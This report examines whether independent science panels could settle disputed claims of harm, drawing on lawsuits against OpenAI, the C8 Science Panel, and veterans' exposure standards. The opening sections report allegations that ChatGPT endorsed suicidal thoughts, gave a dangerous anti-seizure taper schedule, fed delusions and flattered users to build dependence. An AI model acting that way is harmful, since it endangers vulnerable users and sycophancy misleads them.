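# Independent Scientific Panels for Disputed Claims of AI Harm

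## What could a scientific panel settle in a dispute about AI harm?

A science panel is a small group of independent scientists who decide a disputed question of fact about harm. Governments, courts and the parties to lawsuits have used such panels to determine whether chemicals, medical devices, vaccines and herbicides injure people. Artificial intelligence has now produced similar disputes. Families and state governments allege that chatbots have pushed users towards suicide, reinforced their delusions and made them dependent. The companies deny liability, and the disputes are now in court.

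### The lawsuits against chatbot makers

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in the spring of 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that its chatbot, ChatGPT, had isolated their son from the people he loved and had become his suicide coach. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described the suit as the first of its kind against OpenAI, though a family had brought a similar one against Character.AI, another chatbot company, the previous autumn. The judge in that earlier case let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle the cases about teenagers, according to AI Productivity, so those cases will not produce a verdict on what its product did.

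More suits against OpenAI followed in California, and in early 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that twelve of them be coordinated, so that one judge handles the stages before trial. The plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT is an unreasonably dangerous product that reinforced delusional beliefs, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The court joined the cases because it found that they share common questions of law and fact, as Tech Justice Law, which represents many of the plaintiffs, explained in its *Case Update*.

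Governments have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026 and British Columbia in September. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed a complaint in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states share counsel and that their complaints share long passages. Including Florida's, nine state courts now have many of the same claims to consider in parallel.

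The states' main charge is that OpenAI deceived parents and the public by saying its products were safe when they were harmful. The harms they cite include encouraging suicide and violence, giving dangerous medical advice, and feeding paranoia and delusions. Some of OpenAI's models were also sycophantic, meaning that they tended to flatter users and agree with them. The states cite this and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company set out to build dependence. They want court orders that would change how ChatGPT works, plus civil penalties and damages. Some also want limits on self-improving AI models until someone shows that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

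OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, in a statement carried by Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August 2026 it launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards on subjects such as suicide. The launch complicates the states' case because every incident in their complaints may predate it, a possibility that Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) raises. The states reply that the current product may be no less dangerous, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media says some of the new protections do not work as intended.

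In court, OpenAI has also relied on defences that have little to do with science. It asked a judge to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It failed to stop another suit, over a former tech worker who killed his mother and then himself, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Press reports through October 2026 mention no trial date in the coordinated cases or the state suits, and no ruling on whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths.

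### What a plaintiff has to prove

Injury claims depend on causation, which lawyers divide into two questions. General causation is whether an exposure can cause a given harm in people at all, and specific causation is whether it caused that harm in a particular person. For example, smoking can cause lung cancer, but whether it caused the cancer of a smoker who had also spent twenty years around asbestos is a separate question. In cases about drugs and chemicals, a plaintiff normally has to prove both, so a finding against general causation ends every case that depends on it. If the finding is in favour, each plaintiff must still show that the exposure caused their own injury.

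The usual standard of proof in US civil cases is the preponderance of the evidence, which means that a claim is more likely true than not. This is far weaker than the criminal standard, beyond a reasonable doubt, and weaker than what most scientists would want before calling a claim established.

Before a jury hears an expert, the judge decides whether the testimony is admissible. Federal courts used to ask whether the expert's method was generally accepted among the relevant scientists. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court gave judges a more active role. Under the Daubert test, the judge asks whether the testimony fits the facts of the case and whether the method behind it is scientifically reliable, considering factors such as its error rate and whether the work has been peer reviewed (Jurs, *Science Court*, 2010). Appeal courts defer heavily to the trial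 judge, so two judges can reach opposite conclusions about the same expert and both can be upheld. States also set their own rules on experts, so the courts now handling claims against OpenAI may treat the same study differently.

Daubert determines only who may testify. Each side still hires its own experts, and jurors with no training in the subject choose between them. A science panel would supplement or replace that contest with a single answer, and how much the answer matters depends on its legal status. A finding is binding if a contract, statute or judgment bars a party from disputing it later, and advisory if courts and officials may use or ignore it. This status does not depend on the science. DuPont and people living near one of its plants made the findings of the C8 panel, named after a chemical in the residents' drinking water, binding by agreeing beforehand to accept them.

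### Which disputes suit a panel

Disputes about AI harm fall into three kinds: those about general causes, those about single incidents, and those about values or forecasts. Scientists can help much more with some kinds than with others.

A general causal question concerns a population, such as whether companion chatbots raise the risk of suicide among teenagers, or whether heavy use of a sycophantic model makes delusions more likely. The answer does not depend on any one plaintiff's history or on where the case is heard, so there is little sense in ten courts each working it out from scratch with different hired experts. The evidence consists of studies that outsiders can check, and where studies are missing, scientists, unlike a jury, can carry them out. It is uncertain how much research on chatbots can establish, but better data would help to answer questions of this kind.

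A panel would have to specify the product, period, users and outcome it was studying. "Chatbots" covers products with quite different designs, and the version of ChatGPT available to teenagers after August 2026 is not the one they used in 2025. The coordinated California cases arise from one model, GPT-4o, and a finding about it would not automatically apply to its successors.

A scientific panel is less useful in disputes over single incidents. In late October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The court doesn't need a panel to establish that coming off such a drug can kill. The parties will more likely argue about what the chatbot wrote, whether she followed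 it, what her doctors had told her and what she would have done otherwise. The evidence on those points would come from chat logs, medical records and witnesses, which trial courts handle every day.

Raine's case is harder, because suicide has many causes and a chat log does not show what would have happened without the chat. A finding about populations would help a jury judge whether the parents' account is plausible, but it would not show that their son would have lived without ChatGPT.

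Scientists have no special standing on questions of value. Suppose a panel found that a chatbot slightly raises the risk of suicide in a small group of users and relieves loneliness in a much larger one. Legislatures, regulators and juries should decide whether that trade-off is acceptable. A panel would also have difficulty settling forecasts. Idaho's complaint lists "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" among the harms the public has suffered, but there is no series of past collapses from which to estimate a rate. Experts can explain their assumptions and show where they disagree. A vote among them would still be a poll of opinion, and it is hard to see why a company should have to accept it as fact.

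Lawsuits often mix these kinds of questions. The states' deception claim contains a causal question (was the product harmful?), a historical one (what did OpenAI know, and when?) and a judgment about whether the company's statements were misleading. A panel could answer only the causal question. It also could not help decide whether OpenAI had a duty to warn in Florida.

### The science court

The proposal to let scientists judge the factual part of a public controversy goes back to Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who founded the Avco Everett Research Laboratory. In 1967 he called for an "institution for scientific judgment" to handle what he called mixed decisions, in which a government must act on both unsettled science and moral or political preferences. Kantrowitz distrusted the usual advisory committees because their members had often already made up their minds and were not publicly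 accountable. According to Jurs, he wanted to separate the scientific question from the political one and the judge from the advocate, and to publish the result. In 1975 he added cross-examination, so that advocates for each side could question the other's case before scientists acting as judges. Journalists called the scheme the science court, a name Kantrowitz disliked.

In 1976 the Ford administration set up a task force under Kantrowitz, which proposed an experiment, with the National Science Foundation paying for the first case. After hearing the advocates, the judges would publish the uncontested statements, their findings on the contested ones, and the points the evidence could not settle. About 250 people debated the plan at Leesburg, Virginia, that September, and by January 1977 twenty-eight leading scientific organisations had endorsed a trial of the procedure. Jimmy Carter then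 took office with other priorities. The governor of Minnesota tried to use the procedure in a dispute over a high-voltage power line, but the attempt had failed by the spring of 1978 because the utilities and the line's opponents never agreed to it.

The federal experiment never took place, so the evidence on how a science court would work comes mostly from small trials at universities. *The Science Court* (Mazur, 1993) describes several. Mazur, a sociologist who had served on the task force, refereed an exchange about possible health hazards from power lines. Two scientists who believed in the hazard wrote out their factual claims, and their opponents objected that the claims were vague and untestable. The two then revised the list, and the opponents generally found it much improved. The two camps had had almost no direct contact in three years of controversy, and once they compared positions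 point by point, they disagreed about less than either had thought.

In all of Mazur's examples, nobody could resolve the remaining disagreements with existing data. He concluded that a science court didn't need judges, since they would keep reporting that the question was unanswerable. That follows only if the judges cannot obtain new data, for instance by commissioning studies. In disputes about chatbots, the companies hold the records of conversations between users and models, so a panel's access to data may well matter more than the eminence of its members.

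Mazur also noticed that the side losing the policy fight always wanted to take part, while the winning side had to be prodded. This suggests that OpenAI may not volunteer. A company that expects to win its cases, or to settle them at a price it can afford, has little to gain from a panel that might find against it.

### Can facts be separated from values?

Critics of the science court mainly doubted that its judges could isolate the facts. The physicist Barry Casper argued that choosing which questions are significant is already a political act. Others feared that a "supreme court" of science would intimidate dissenters. In Mazur's experience, separating facts from policy caused no serious trouble. For example, one can ask whether the chemicals at Love Canal, a contaminated neighbourhood in New York State, made residents ill without taking a view on what anyone should do about it. This seems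 right, but it doesn't answer Casper's point. Asking a panel only whether chatbots contribute to suicides, and not whether they prevent any, would favour the plaintiffs. Limiting it to the average user, and leaving out teenagers already in distress, would favour the company.

A deeper version of the objection concerns the standard of proof. In *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions*, Cranor (1993) pointed out that research scientists guard mainly against false positives, which means reporting an effect that isn't there. Public health officials worry more about false negatives, because missing a real hazard leaves people exposed to it. Which error is worse is a policy question, and the answer determines how much evidence is enough.

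Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant only if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Suppose a study finds that heavy users of a chatbot attempt suicide more often than other people, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 8% of the time. The study would count as negative, yet together with other evidence it might persuade a juror, who has to decide only what is more likely than not. Cranor compared the 5% rule to proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The comparison is loose, since a significance level is not the probability that a claim is false, but his worry is sound. A panel that applies the standards of research journals to a civil dispute demands stronger evidence from the people who say they were hurt than the civil standard requires, and the public may take its finding of "not enough evidence" to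 mean "safe".

Vice President Al Gore's review of the federal government dismissed the science court, largely on the ground that scientific and policy issues may not be separable. Kantrowitz (1995) replied in *The Separation of Facts and Values* that "you can better separate facts and values if you try", though he conceded that the decision to try is itself a value judgement. That is a fair reply to people who think separation is hopeless, but it doesn't address Cranor's point, because somebody still has to choose the standard of proof, and scientists have no special authority to do so. The parties to a dispute, or a legislature, can choose the standard before the panel starts work and leave the scientists to apply it. The C8 settlement did this by defining a "probable link" as one that is more likely than not on the weight of the available evidence. The panel then had to decide for each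 disease whether the evidence met that standard.

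## How did the C8 Science Panel reach its findings?

C8, also called perfluorooctanoic acid or PFOA, is a man-made chemical with eight carbon atoms in each molecule. From the 1950s DuPont used it to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. The plant released C8 into the Ohio River and the air, and it spread into the groundwater and wells that supplied nearby towns. In *The C8 Health Project* (2009), Frisbee, Brooks and colleagues trace the legal dispute to a local family who sold DuPont farmland in 1984. DuPont turned the land into a dump for the plant's waste, and the family alleged that chemicals from it had made them ill and killed almost 300 of their cattle. DuPont settled with them confidentially in 2001, but studies and official reports connected with the case had made other residents more aware of what was in their water.

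In August 2001 thirteen residents sued DuPont on behalf of everyone in the area whose drinking water contained measurable C8. They wanted DuPont to pay for medical monitoring, which is regular testing of people who are not yet ill but have a raised risk of disease. Under West Virginia law they had to show that C8 was a "proven hazardous substance". The state's supreme court had already held in *Bower v. Westinghouse* that this required scientific evidence of a "probable link" between the substance and human disease. Bilott (2010), one of the residents' lawyers, explained in a letter to the panel that a judge or jury would normally have decided whether there was such a link. After three years of litigation the two sides agreed to let independent scientists decide, whom Bilott called a "surrogate jury".

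### The bargain between DuPont and the residents

The fixed part of the settlement was worth about $107 million, including $70 million for the residents, filters for six public water systems and the creation of the science panel. DuPont would owe up to $235 million more for medical monitoring if the panel linked C8 to any disease. An Associated Press estimate carried by WaterWorld's *DuPont reaches settlement with C-8 class action group* (2004) therefore put the total cost between $107 million and $343 million.

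The panel had to judge each disease separately. Under the agreement, a probable link meant that, "based upon the weight of the available scientific evidence", the panel thought it "more likely than not that there is a link" between C8 and the disease "among Class Members". The class consisted of about 80,000 people who had drunk water containing at least 0.05 parts per billion of C8 for a year or more.

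If the panel found a probable link, DuPont could not contest general causation for that disease in any injury or death suit by a class member. It could still contest specific causation, by arguing that something other than C8 had made the particular plaintiff ill, and it could dispute the damages. If the panel found no probable link, class members permanently gave up every injury and death claim against DuPont that blamed C8 for that disease, including claims they had not yet filed. This applied whether the C8 had reached them through water, air or soil.

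All injury suits had to wait until the panel finished, which took about seven years. The settlement paused the legal time limits for filing suit in the meantime. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio's *Evidentiary Motions Order No. 9* (2016), issued in the injury litigation that followed, treats the delay as something the residents accepted in return for not having to prove general causation. DuPont gained seven years without having to defend the claims, and permanent protection against suits over any disease the panel did not link to C8.

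Both sides could accept these terms partly because neither could be sure of the answer in 2004. *Epidemiologic Evidence on the Health Effects of Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA)* (Steenland, Fletcher and Savitz, 2010), a review by the panel's members, still described the data on human health as sparse. DuPont therefore could not count on winning, unlike the reluctant parties Mazur described.

Some accounts date the settlement to 2004 and others, including the federal court order, to 2005. Both dates are defensible because the settlement took several steps, listed in *Class Action Settlement Documents*, a page by Hill Peterson Carper Bee & Deitzler, one of the residents' law firms. Negotiators reached an agreement in principle in Boston on 4 September 2004. The Wood County Circuit Court in West Virginia gave preliminary approval on 23 November 2004 and final approval on 28 February 2005.

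### The panel and the survey

The agreement called for three epidemiologists, scientists who study patterns of disease in populations. With three members, no vote could tie. Lawyers for both sides interviewed the candidates and jointly chose Tony Fletcher of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, David Savitz of Mount Sinai School of Medicine in New York and Kyle Steenland of Emory University in Atlanta. DuPont paid for their work, but their contracts were with a company that administered the settlement.

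The settlement had included $70 million for the residents without specifying how to distribute it. The two sides later decided to spend it on a health survey that paid participants. Brookmar, a company created for the purpose, ran the survey under the court's supervision and separately from the panel. Anyone who could document a year's exposure to the contaminated water at home, work or school could join. Participants received $150 for completing a health questionnaire and $250 for giving blood.

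Between August 2005 and August 2006, 69,030 people took part. If all collected the full $400, the payments came to almost $28 million. The panel's later cancer study, *Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) Exposures and Incident Cancers among Adults*, estimated that 81% of adults then living in the area had participated. *Predictors of PFOA Levels in a Community Surrounding a Chemical Plant* points out that a rate for everyone eligible could not be calculated, because the number of former residents was unknown. The payments probably raised participation, since class members received their share of the settlement by taking part.

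Nurses drew the blood in temporary offices in each water district. Laboratories measured C8 and nine related chemicals, along with cholesterol, liver function and other signs of health, and Brookmar's staff checked 18 kinds of diagnosis against medical records. Brookmar also sent duplicate samples to a second laboratory. Frisbee and colleagues report that the two laboratories' readings differed by about 30% during the first four months because of a calibration problem at the main laboratory. The main laboratory then retested some 25,000 samples. Without the duplicates, the panel would have started with wrong exposure figures for more than a third of participants.

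### Why the survey was not enough

The lawyers had written a two-stage research plan into the settlement. In the first stage, the panel would study the community and look for associations, meaning correlations between C8 and a disease that seemed to merit further research. The panel would move to the second stage, studies that tested the hypothesis, only if it found an association, and it had to complete those studies before it could announce a probable link.

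The panel rejected this sequence because the first stage, a survey, recorded people's C8 blood levels and illnesses at the same time, so it could not show on its own which had come first. In July 2005 the members gave the example that the survey might show that people with more C8 in their blood also had higher cholesterol, which raises the risk of heart disease. To learn whether C8 caused heart disease, they would need to follow people over time. They therefore wanted Brookmar's consent form to let them contact participants again and link their survey answers to later records.

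The residents' lawyers objected in August 2005. They told the panel that the settlement did not ask it to establish causation, only a link that was more likely than not, and they questioned the need for long follow-up studies. Their clients were waiting for medical tests, so they had good reason to want a quick answer. But a first stage based on weak data might have missed a real effect, and residents stood to lose every claim over a disease the panel did not link to C8.

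Savitz later gave a further reason for doing new research. He told Holtcamp (2012), in *Pregnancy-Induced Hypertension "Probably Linked" to PFOA Contamination*, that the panel had originally planned to rely on the survey and the published literature. The members then realised that although animal studies had connected C8 with tumours, newborn deaths and thyroid problems, few studies had looked at people.

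### Twelve studies

The panel carried out 12 studies. The largest followed adults from the survey over time. Of those adults, 74% had agreed to further contact, and 82% of that group completed one or two more questionnaires between 2008 and 2011. The people who completed them made up only about 61% of the original adults, but they did not differ significantly from the rest in age, sex, education, water district or C8 level, so the losses probably did little to distort the results.

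Another study examined deaths among workers at the plant, and one compared cancer cases with estimated C8 levels across the surrounding communities. A further study measured changes in the same people's blood between 2005 and 2010. Local water systems had begun filtering out C8 in 2007, and "bad" (LDL) cholesterol tended to fall in people whose C8 levels fell. Comparing each person's later results with their earlier ones is useful because a family history of high cholesterol, for example, cannot explain the change.

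The 12 studies cost about $35 million. The federal court order puts the cost at "more than $20 million", and Hill Peterson Carper Bee & Deitzler's *C8 Class Action Settlement Details* puts it at more than $30 million. All three figures can be right if the lower two are minimums. The court cites a clause of the settlement agreement, which the parties wrote before the panel began work, so its figure is probably not the final cost. The court may also have used a different sum by mistake, since the settlement reserved $20 million of the residents' $70 million for health and education projects. None of these figures includes the survey, which cost $70 million and brought the total to about $105 million.

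### Disputes over data and delay

The panel wanted to study illness among DuPont's employees, who had generally had more exposure to C8 than their neighbours. DuPont told it to stop. The residents' lawyers asked the court to enforce the settlement, and the West Virginia Record's *Settlement terms argued in DuPont case* describes the hearing. DuPont had already studied more than 6,000 employees and found slightly elevated levels of kidney cancer, heart disease and diabetes, but said the figures were not significant enough to show a link to C8. The company argued that the panel might have a right to data but not to run the study.

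Harry Deitzler, who represented the residents, replied that employers do not hire people who are visibly ill, so a workforce is usually healthier than the general public. Comparing the two can hide a real effect. The judge ordered DuPont to comply with any request that the panel could show was necessary. The panel later obtained a list of 6,026 workers from an earlier company study and included workers in its cancer research. The panel thus got part of what it had wanted, but it relied on a group that DuPont had put together.

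The panel could not obtain some other data. About a quarter of the adults in the survey had not agreed to further contact. The available data on high blood pressure in pregnancy did not distinguish ordinary cases from preeclampsia, a life-threatening condition in which protein also appears in the urine.

The public could see little of the panel's work. Its quarterly progress reports went only to DuPont and the residents' lawyers, according to Hur Herald's *Judge Says Public Should Know More About DuPont's C-8 Problem* (2007). Judge J. D. Beane told the panel to make more information public but did not rule on the progress reports. The residents' lawyers filed copies with the court in January 2009.

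The work also took longer than the court wanted. The panel did not receive the survey data until April 2008, almost two years after Brookmar finished collecting it. In January 2010 Fletcher was still asking the parties how to interpret "probable link", and Bilott answered for the residents that the evidence only had to lean towards a link "even in the slightest degree".

In 2011 Judge Beane suggested dismissing the panel. *"Why not sooner?" asks Judge Beane* (Lyons, 2011) describes his frustration at a hearing that May, when the panel expected to need another year. Dismissal would have left both sides without the findings their rights depended on. The panel continued its work but missed a deadline in July 2012 because it had underestimated how hard the borderline cases would be (Associated Press, *C8 Science Panel Needs More Time on Health Reports*).

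Oversight by two opposing sides slowed the panel down, but the dispute over the workers suggests that it also protected the panel somewhat. When DuPont tried to stop the study, the residents' lawyers went to court, which the panel's three scientists would have found hard to do alone.

DuPont told a federal court in 2015 that it did not contest the "validity and reliability" of the panel's reports, according to an opinion by the judge in charge of the injury suits (Sargus, 2015, *In re E. I. Du Pont De Nemours & Co*). That concession is weaker evidence than it looks, because DuPont had already promised not to contest general causation.

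### Six links

The panel announced its first findings in December 2011, when it linked C8 to high blood pressure in pregnancy but found no probable link to birth defects, miscarriage, stillbirth or preterm birth. By April 2012 it had also linked C8 to testicular and kidney cancer and had found no link to 19 other cancers. It then linked C8 to thyroid disease and ulcerative colitis, an inflammation of the bowel. Its last reports, on 29 October 2012, added high cholesterol (West Virginia Record, *Science Panel releases final C8 exposure reports, adds new disease to list*). The panel assessed 55 diseases and linked six of them to C8.

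For each disease, the panel considered whether risk rose with exposure, whether chance could explain the pattern and whether toxicology made an effect plausible, according to a presentation published by the National Academies. With so many diseases, chance was a serious concern, as the panel acknowledged in its reports. If C8 had no effect on any of them and the panel had run one test for each at the usual 5% level, two or three would still be expected to appear significant. The panel compared studies with different weaknesses because it could not rely on one striking result. For high blood pressure in pregnancy, it had six studies, five of which its members had conducted with collaborators. Savitz said that each had limitations and that they pointed "variably and modestly" towards an association, but that together they contained a real signal.

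The evidence on kidney cancer was also mixed. Boston, Keck and colleagues (2025), in *The evolution of PFAS epidemiology*, set out the results that the panel had in front of it:

- In the follow-up study, the most exposed quarter of residents developed kidney cancer at about twice the rate of the least exposed. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, ran from 1.07 to 3.88 times.
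- The same study also left out exposure in the ten years before diagnosis, since cancers take time to develop. The ratio then fell to 1.5, with an interval from 0.72 to 3.13, which includes the possibility of no effect.
- In the study of communities, the odds of kidney cancer doubled among people with high estimated C8 levels, but the increase was statistically significant in only one community out of six.
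- Among workers, those with the most exposure had a higher risk than those with less, but the workforce as a whole did not have a clearly higher risk than the US population.

The panel described these inconsistencies in its report and still concluded that the excess cases indicated a probable link.

Boston and colleagues, who work for the consulting firm Roux, argue that later research does not support that conclusion. Of the four main studies they review, two found no association, one found a higher risk in some analyses, and one found a higher risk only for the most common type of kidney cancer in women. In an analysis combining earlier studies, exposed people had an estimated 1.23 times the risk of others, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.51.

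These results are a reason to be less confident about kidney cancer, but they do not show that the panel was wrong. The combined estimate narrowly misses statistical significance and still suggests a higher risk, so treating it as negative repeats the mistake that Cranor warned about. The review also concludes that C8 does not cause kidney cancer, yet states that it did not attempt a full assessment of causation, which would have included animal studies and biological mechanisms. Under the settlement, moreover, the panel was to judge the evidence available at the time.

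Fletcher told Holtcamp that in finding no link between C8 and the other outcomes of pregnancy, the panel was not claiming that C8 had no effect on them. It had found too little evidence to support a link, either because there was no effect or because the studies were too small to detect one. Small numbers matter most for rare diseases. Yet Hill Peterson Carper Bee & Deitzler's *The C8 Science Panel* says that the panel "definitively excluded any link" to diseases other than the six it had linked to C8. This describes the legal result better than the science, because a class member with a rare disease lost the right to sue even if the panel found no link only because too few neighbours had the same illness.

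In January 2013, the parties agreed to treat the findings as final. A second panel, of three doctors, decided which tests to offer for the six linked diseases. About 3,500 class members filed injury suits. That September, a court put West Virginia University in charge of preserving the survey and study data and sharing them with other researchers.

### Why C8 was unusually easy to study

The panel had only one chemical to study, and could measure it in blood. The body does not break C8 down and takes about three years to get rid of half of it, so one blood sample reflects years of exposure. Researchers could also estimate earlier levels from where people had lived and which water they had drunk. Neither method relied on people remembering how much of a product they had used.

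The average C8 level in participants' blood was about 33 nanograms per millilitre, some six times the national average, but exposure varied widely between water districts. In Little Hocking, Ohio, one later plaintiff drank water containing 20 to 116 times the concentration needed to qualify for the class. The panel could therefore compare heavily exposed people with less exposed people from the same area who were similar in many other ways.

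People's exposure to C8 depended largely on where they lived and worked, and most residents did not know it was in their water. Illness was therefore unlikely to have led them to drink more of it. Chatbot use is harder to interpret because people who are already lonely or distressed may turn to a chatbot for that reason.

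## How strong must the evidence be before a panel finds a link?

The C8 settlement required the panel to find a link if one was "more likely than not". People use that phrase for both the probability that an exposure raises the risk of a disease at all and the share of cases among exposed people that the exposure explains. A panel that confuses the two may dismiss a real hazard because its effect is modest.

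### The probability of a link and the share of cases

Suppose that over ten years 10 in every 1,000 people develop a disease, and that among people who work with a certain solvent the figure is 14. The relative risk (RR), which is the rate among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people, is 1.4. If the solvent is responsible for the whole difference, it added 4 cases to the 10 that would have occurred anyway, so it explains 4 cases in 14, or 29%. The general formula for this share is

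(RR − 1) / RR

Epidemiologists call the result the attributable fraction. It is 50% at an RR of 2 and 67% at an RR of 3, so the exposure explains most of the cases among exposed people only when it more than doubles their risk.

The formula is meaningful only if the exposure causes the disease. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives the standard definition, which includes the condition "assuming the exposures are causal". How likely the exposure is to be causal depends on how many people the researchers followed, whether separate studies agree, and whether the exposed and unexposed groups differed in some other way that affects health.

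The strength of the evidence that the solvent raises the risk doesn't determine the share of cases the solvent explains. Several large, careful studies could make it almost certain that the solvent raises the risk by 40%, but it would still explain only 29% of the cases. A single small study might report an RR of 3, which would put the share at 67%, and still leave a panel doubting that there was any effect.

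General causation concerns only the first quantity. It does not require C8 to have caused most of the cases, so the panel could properly find a link when the relative risk was below 2.

Small relative risks can also harm many people. In the solvent example, a million exposed workers would suffer 4,000 extra cases. The UK's Industrial Injuries Advisory Council (IIAC), which recommends which work-related diseases should qualify for a state benefit, makes a similar point about shift work in *Deciding which diseases should be covered by Industrial Injuries Disablement Benefit (IIDB)* (2015). If shift work raised the risk of heart disease by 20%, it would explain only one in six cases among shift workers. But because shift work and heart disease are both common, many people could be suffering an avoidable illness.

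### What the formula cannot show about one person

Courts have often treated the attributable fraction as the probability that an exposure caused one plaintiff's illness. On this reading, there is a 29% chance that the solvent caused an exposed worker's disease, so the worker loses the case. According to a passage on California law quoted by Schachtman Law, a lawyer's blog, studies offered to prove specific causation must show an RR above 2.0 to be useful to a jury. The blog also cites a ruling that Texas law requires a doubling of risk.

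Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, showed that this reading is wrong in general. They imagined a group of military personnel exposed to radiation by a nuclear weapons test. Over the next 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, but only 18 would have done so without the test. The formula gives 6 in 24, or 25%.

Two different processes could produce those numbers. The radiation might have caused mutations in only six people, in which case it harmed 6 of the 24. Or it might have brought forward every case of leukaemia by five years. Without the radiation, the six people who fell ill in the last five years of the study would still have been healthy when it ended, and the other 18 would have fallen ill during the study, but five years later. The radiation would then have harmed all 24, since each lost five healthy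 years. A study that counts cases finds 24 instead of 18 either way, and a larger study couldn't distinguish the two processes. Only knowledge of how radiation causes leukaemia could do that.

Greenland and Robins therefore distinguish the excess fraction, the share of cases that would not have occurred by the end of the period, from the etiologic fraction, the share in which the exposure played any causal part. The formula estimates the excess fraction. Applying a law that compensates people whose illness the exposure probably caused requires the etiologic fraction, which is never smaller and may be much larger. Using the excess fraction instead biases the result against the plaintiff. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* describes this mistake as a common fallacy.

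In *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean case about smokers with lung cancer, Broadbent (2015) argued that the formula still has a use in court. It gives a lower bound on the probability that the exposure caused a typical case of the disease. If smokers are 20 times as likely as non-smokers to develop lung cancer, the probability that smoking caused a typical smoker's cancer is at least 95%. With an RR of 1.4, the probability is at least 29%, and it could be well above half. So an RR over 2 can help a plaintiff prove specific causation, but an RR under 2 does not by itself show that the exposure probably wasn't the cause.

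Broadbent's bound holds only if the plaintiff is typical of the people in the studies and the RR compares the proportions of people who fell ill over a fixed period. Greenland and Robins found that the same formula can give a result that is too high or too low when applied to rates per year, although the two kinds of ratio are close for rare diseases.

Schachtman Law concedes that objections of this sort are "potentially true" but replies that the burden of proof remains on the person making the claim. That is a reasonable rule for deciding who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. A plaintiff who can offer only a relative risk of 1.4, with no evidence about the mechanism or their own exposure, has not shown that the exposure more likely than not harmed them. But a panel would be wrong to conclude from this that the exposure probably did not harm the plaintiff. The same difficulty would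 arise with chatbots, because a study that counts suicidal crises over a year cannot distinguish crises that would not otherwise have happened from those that a chatbot made happen sooner.

### Agent Orange: association or causation?

The standard of evidence decided the outcome for American veterans who had been near Agent Orange, a herbicide containing dioxin that US forces sprayed in Vietnam. In April 1985 the Veterans Administration, which handled their benefits, proposed to compensate only one disease, a skin condition called chloracne. The agency said that sound evidence did "not support a causal association" between dioxin and any other disease, according to *Nehmer v. US Veterans' Admin* (1989), a decision of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The court held that Congress had intended a looser test, a statistical association, and struck down the rule. NVLSP's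 *Five Decades of VA Service Connection Presumptions* (2022), a report by veterans' advocates, describes this as one of several cases in which officials kept diseases off the compensation list by demanding proof of cause and effect.

Congress wrote the looser test into the Agent Orange Act of 1991. An association counted as positive if the credible evidence for it "is equal to or outweighs the credible evidence against the association" (US Code, 2017). The official in charge also had to consider whether each study's results were statistically significant, could be replicated and would withstand peer review. Once a disease qualified, the law treated military service as its cause in any veteran with the relevant exposure, unless someone proved otherwise. This presumption meant that the veteran did not have to prove specific causation.

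The Act also required a scientific review every two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Veterans Affairs*. The Institute of Medicine, then part of the National Academies, carried out the reviews and sorted diseases into four categories:

- sufficient evidence of an association
- limited or suggestive evidence of an association
- inadequate or insufficient evidence to determine whether an association exists
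- limited or suggestive evidence of no association

The reviewers used the second category when studies pointed to an association but chance, bias or some other difference between the groups could still explain it. They did not say which categories deserved benefits. The government gave a presumption to some diseases in the second category, including type 2 diabetes, but for years refused one for high blood pressure. The National Academies moved high blood pressure to the top category in 2018, but veterans had to wait until Congress added the presumption in the PACT Act of 2022, which expanded care and benefits for veterans exposed to toxic substances during service. The act also set up a new general procedure for deciding on such presumptions.

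One weakness of the 1991 test is that it measured only the balance of the evidence, not the amount. Two small studies that contradicted each other counted the same as twenty large ones that were evenly split. The Institute's categories were more informative because they put a disease with almost no research behind it in the third category, regardless of what the few studies found.

### Camp Lejeune: a lower standard in court

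The PACT Act contained a separate law for people who had lived or worked at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base in North Carolina where industrial solvents contaminated the drinking water for decades. The Camp Lejeune Justice Act lets anyone exposed to the water for at least 30 days between August 1953 and December 1987 sue the federal government. Plaintiffs must produce evidence that a causal relationship exists or is "at least as likely as not". By May 2026, people had filed 3,744 lawsuits, as well as about 407,000 claims with the Navy, according to the parties' *Joint Status Report* (2026).

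The statute's wording matches a scheme that the Institute of Medicine proposed in 2008 to replace the Agent Orange categories. The new scheme concerned causation instead of association and sorted diseases into four groups: "sufficient", "equipoise and above", "below equipoise" and "against". Equipoise means that the evidence is evenly balanced. The standard is slightly lower than the ordinary civil one, only because the plaintiff also wins when the evidence is evenly balanced.

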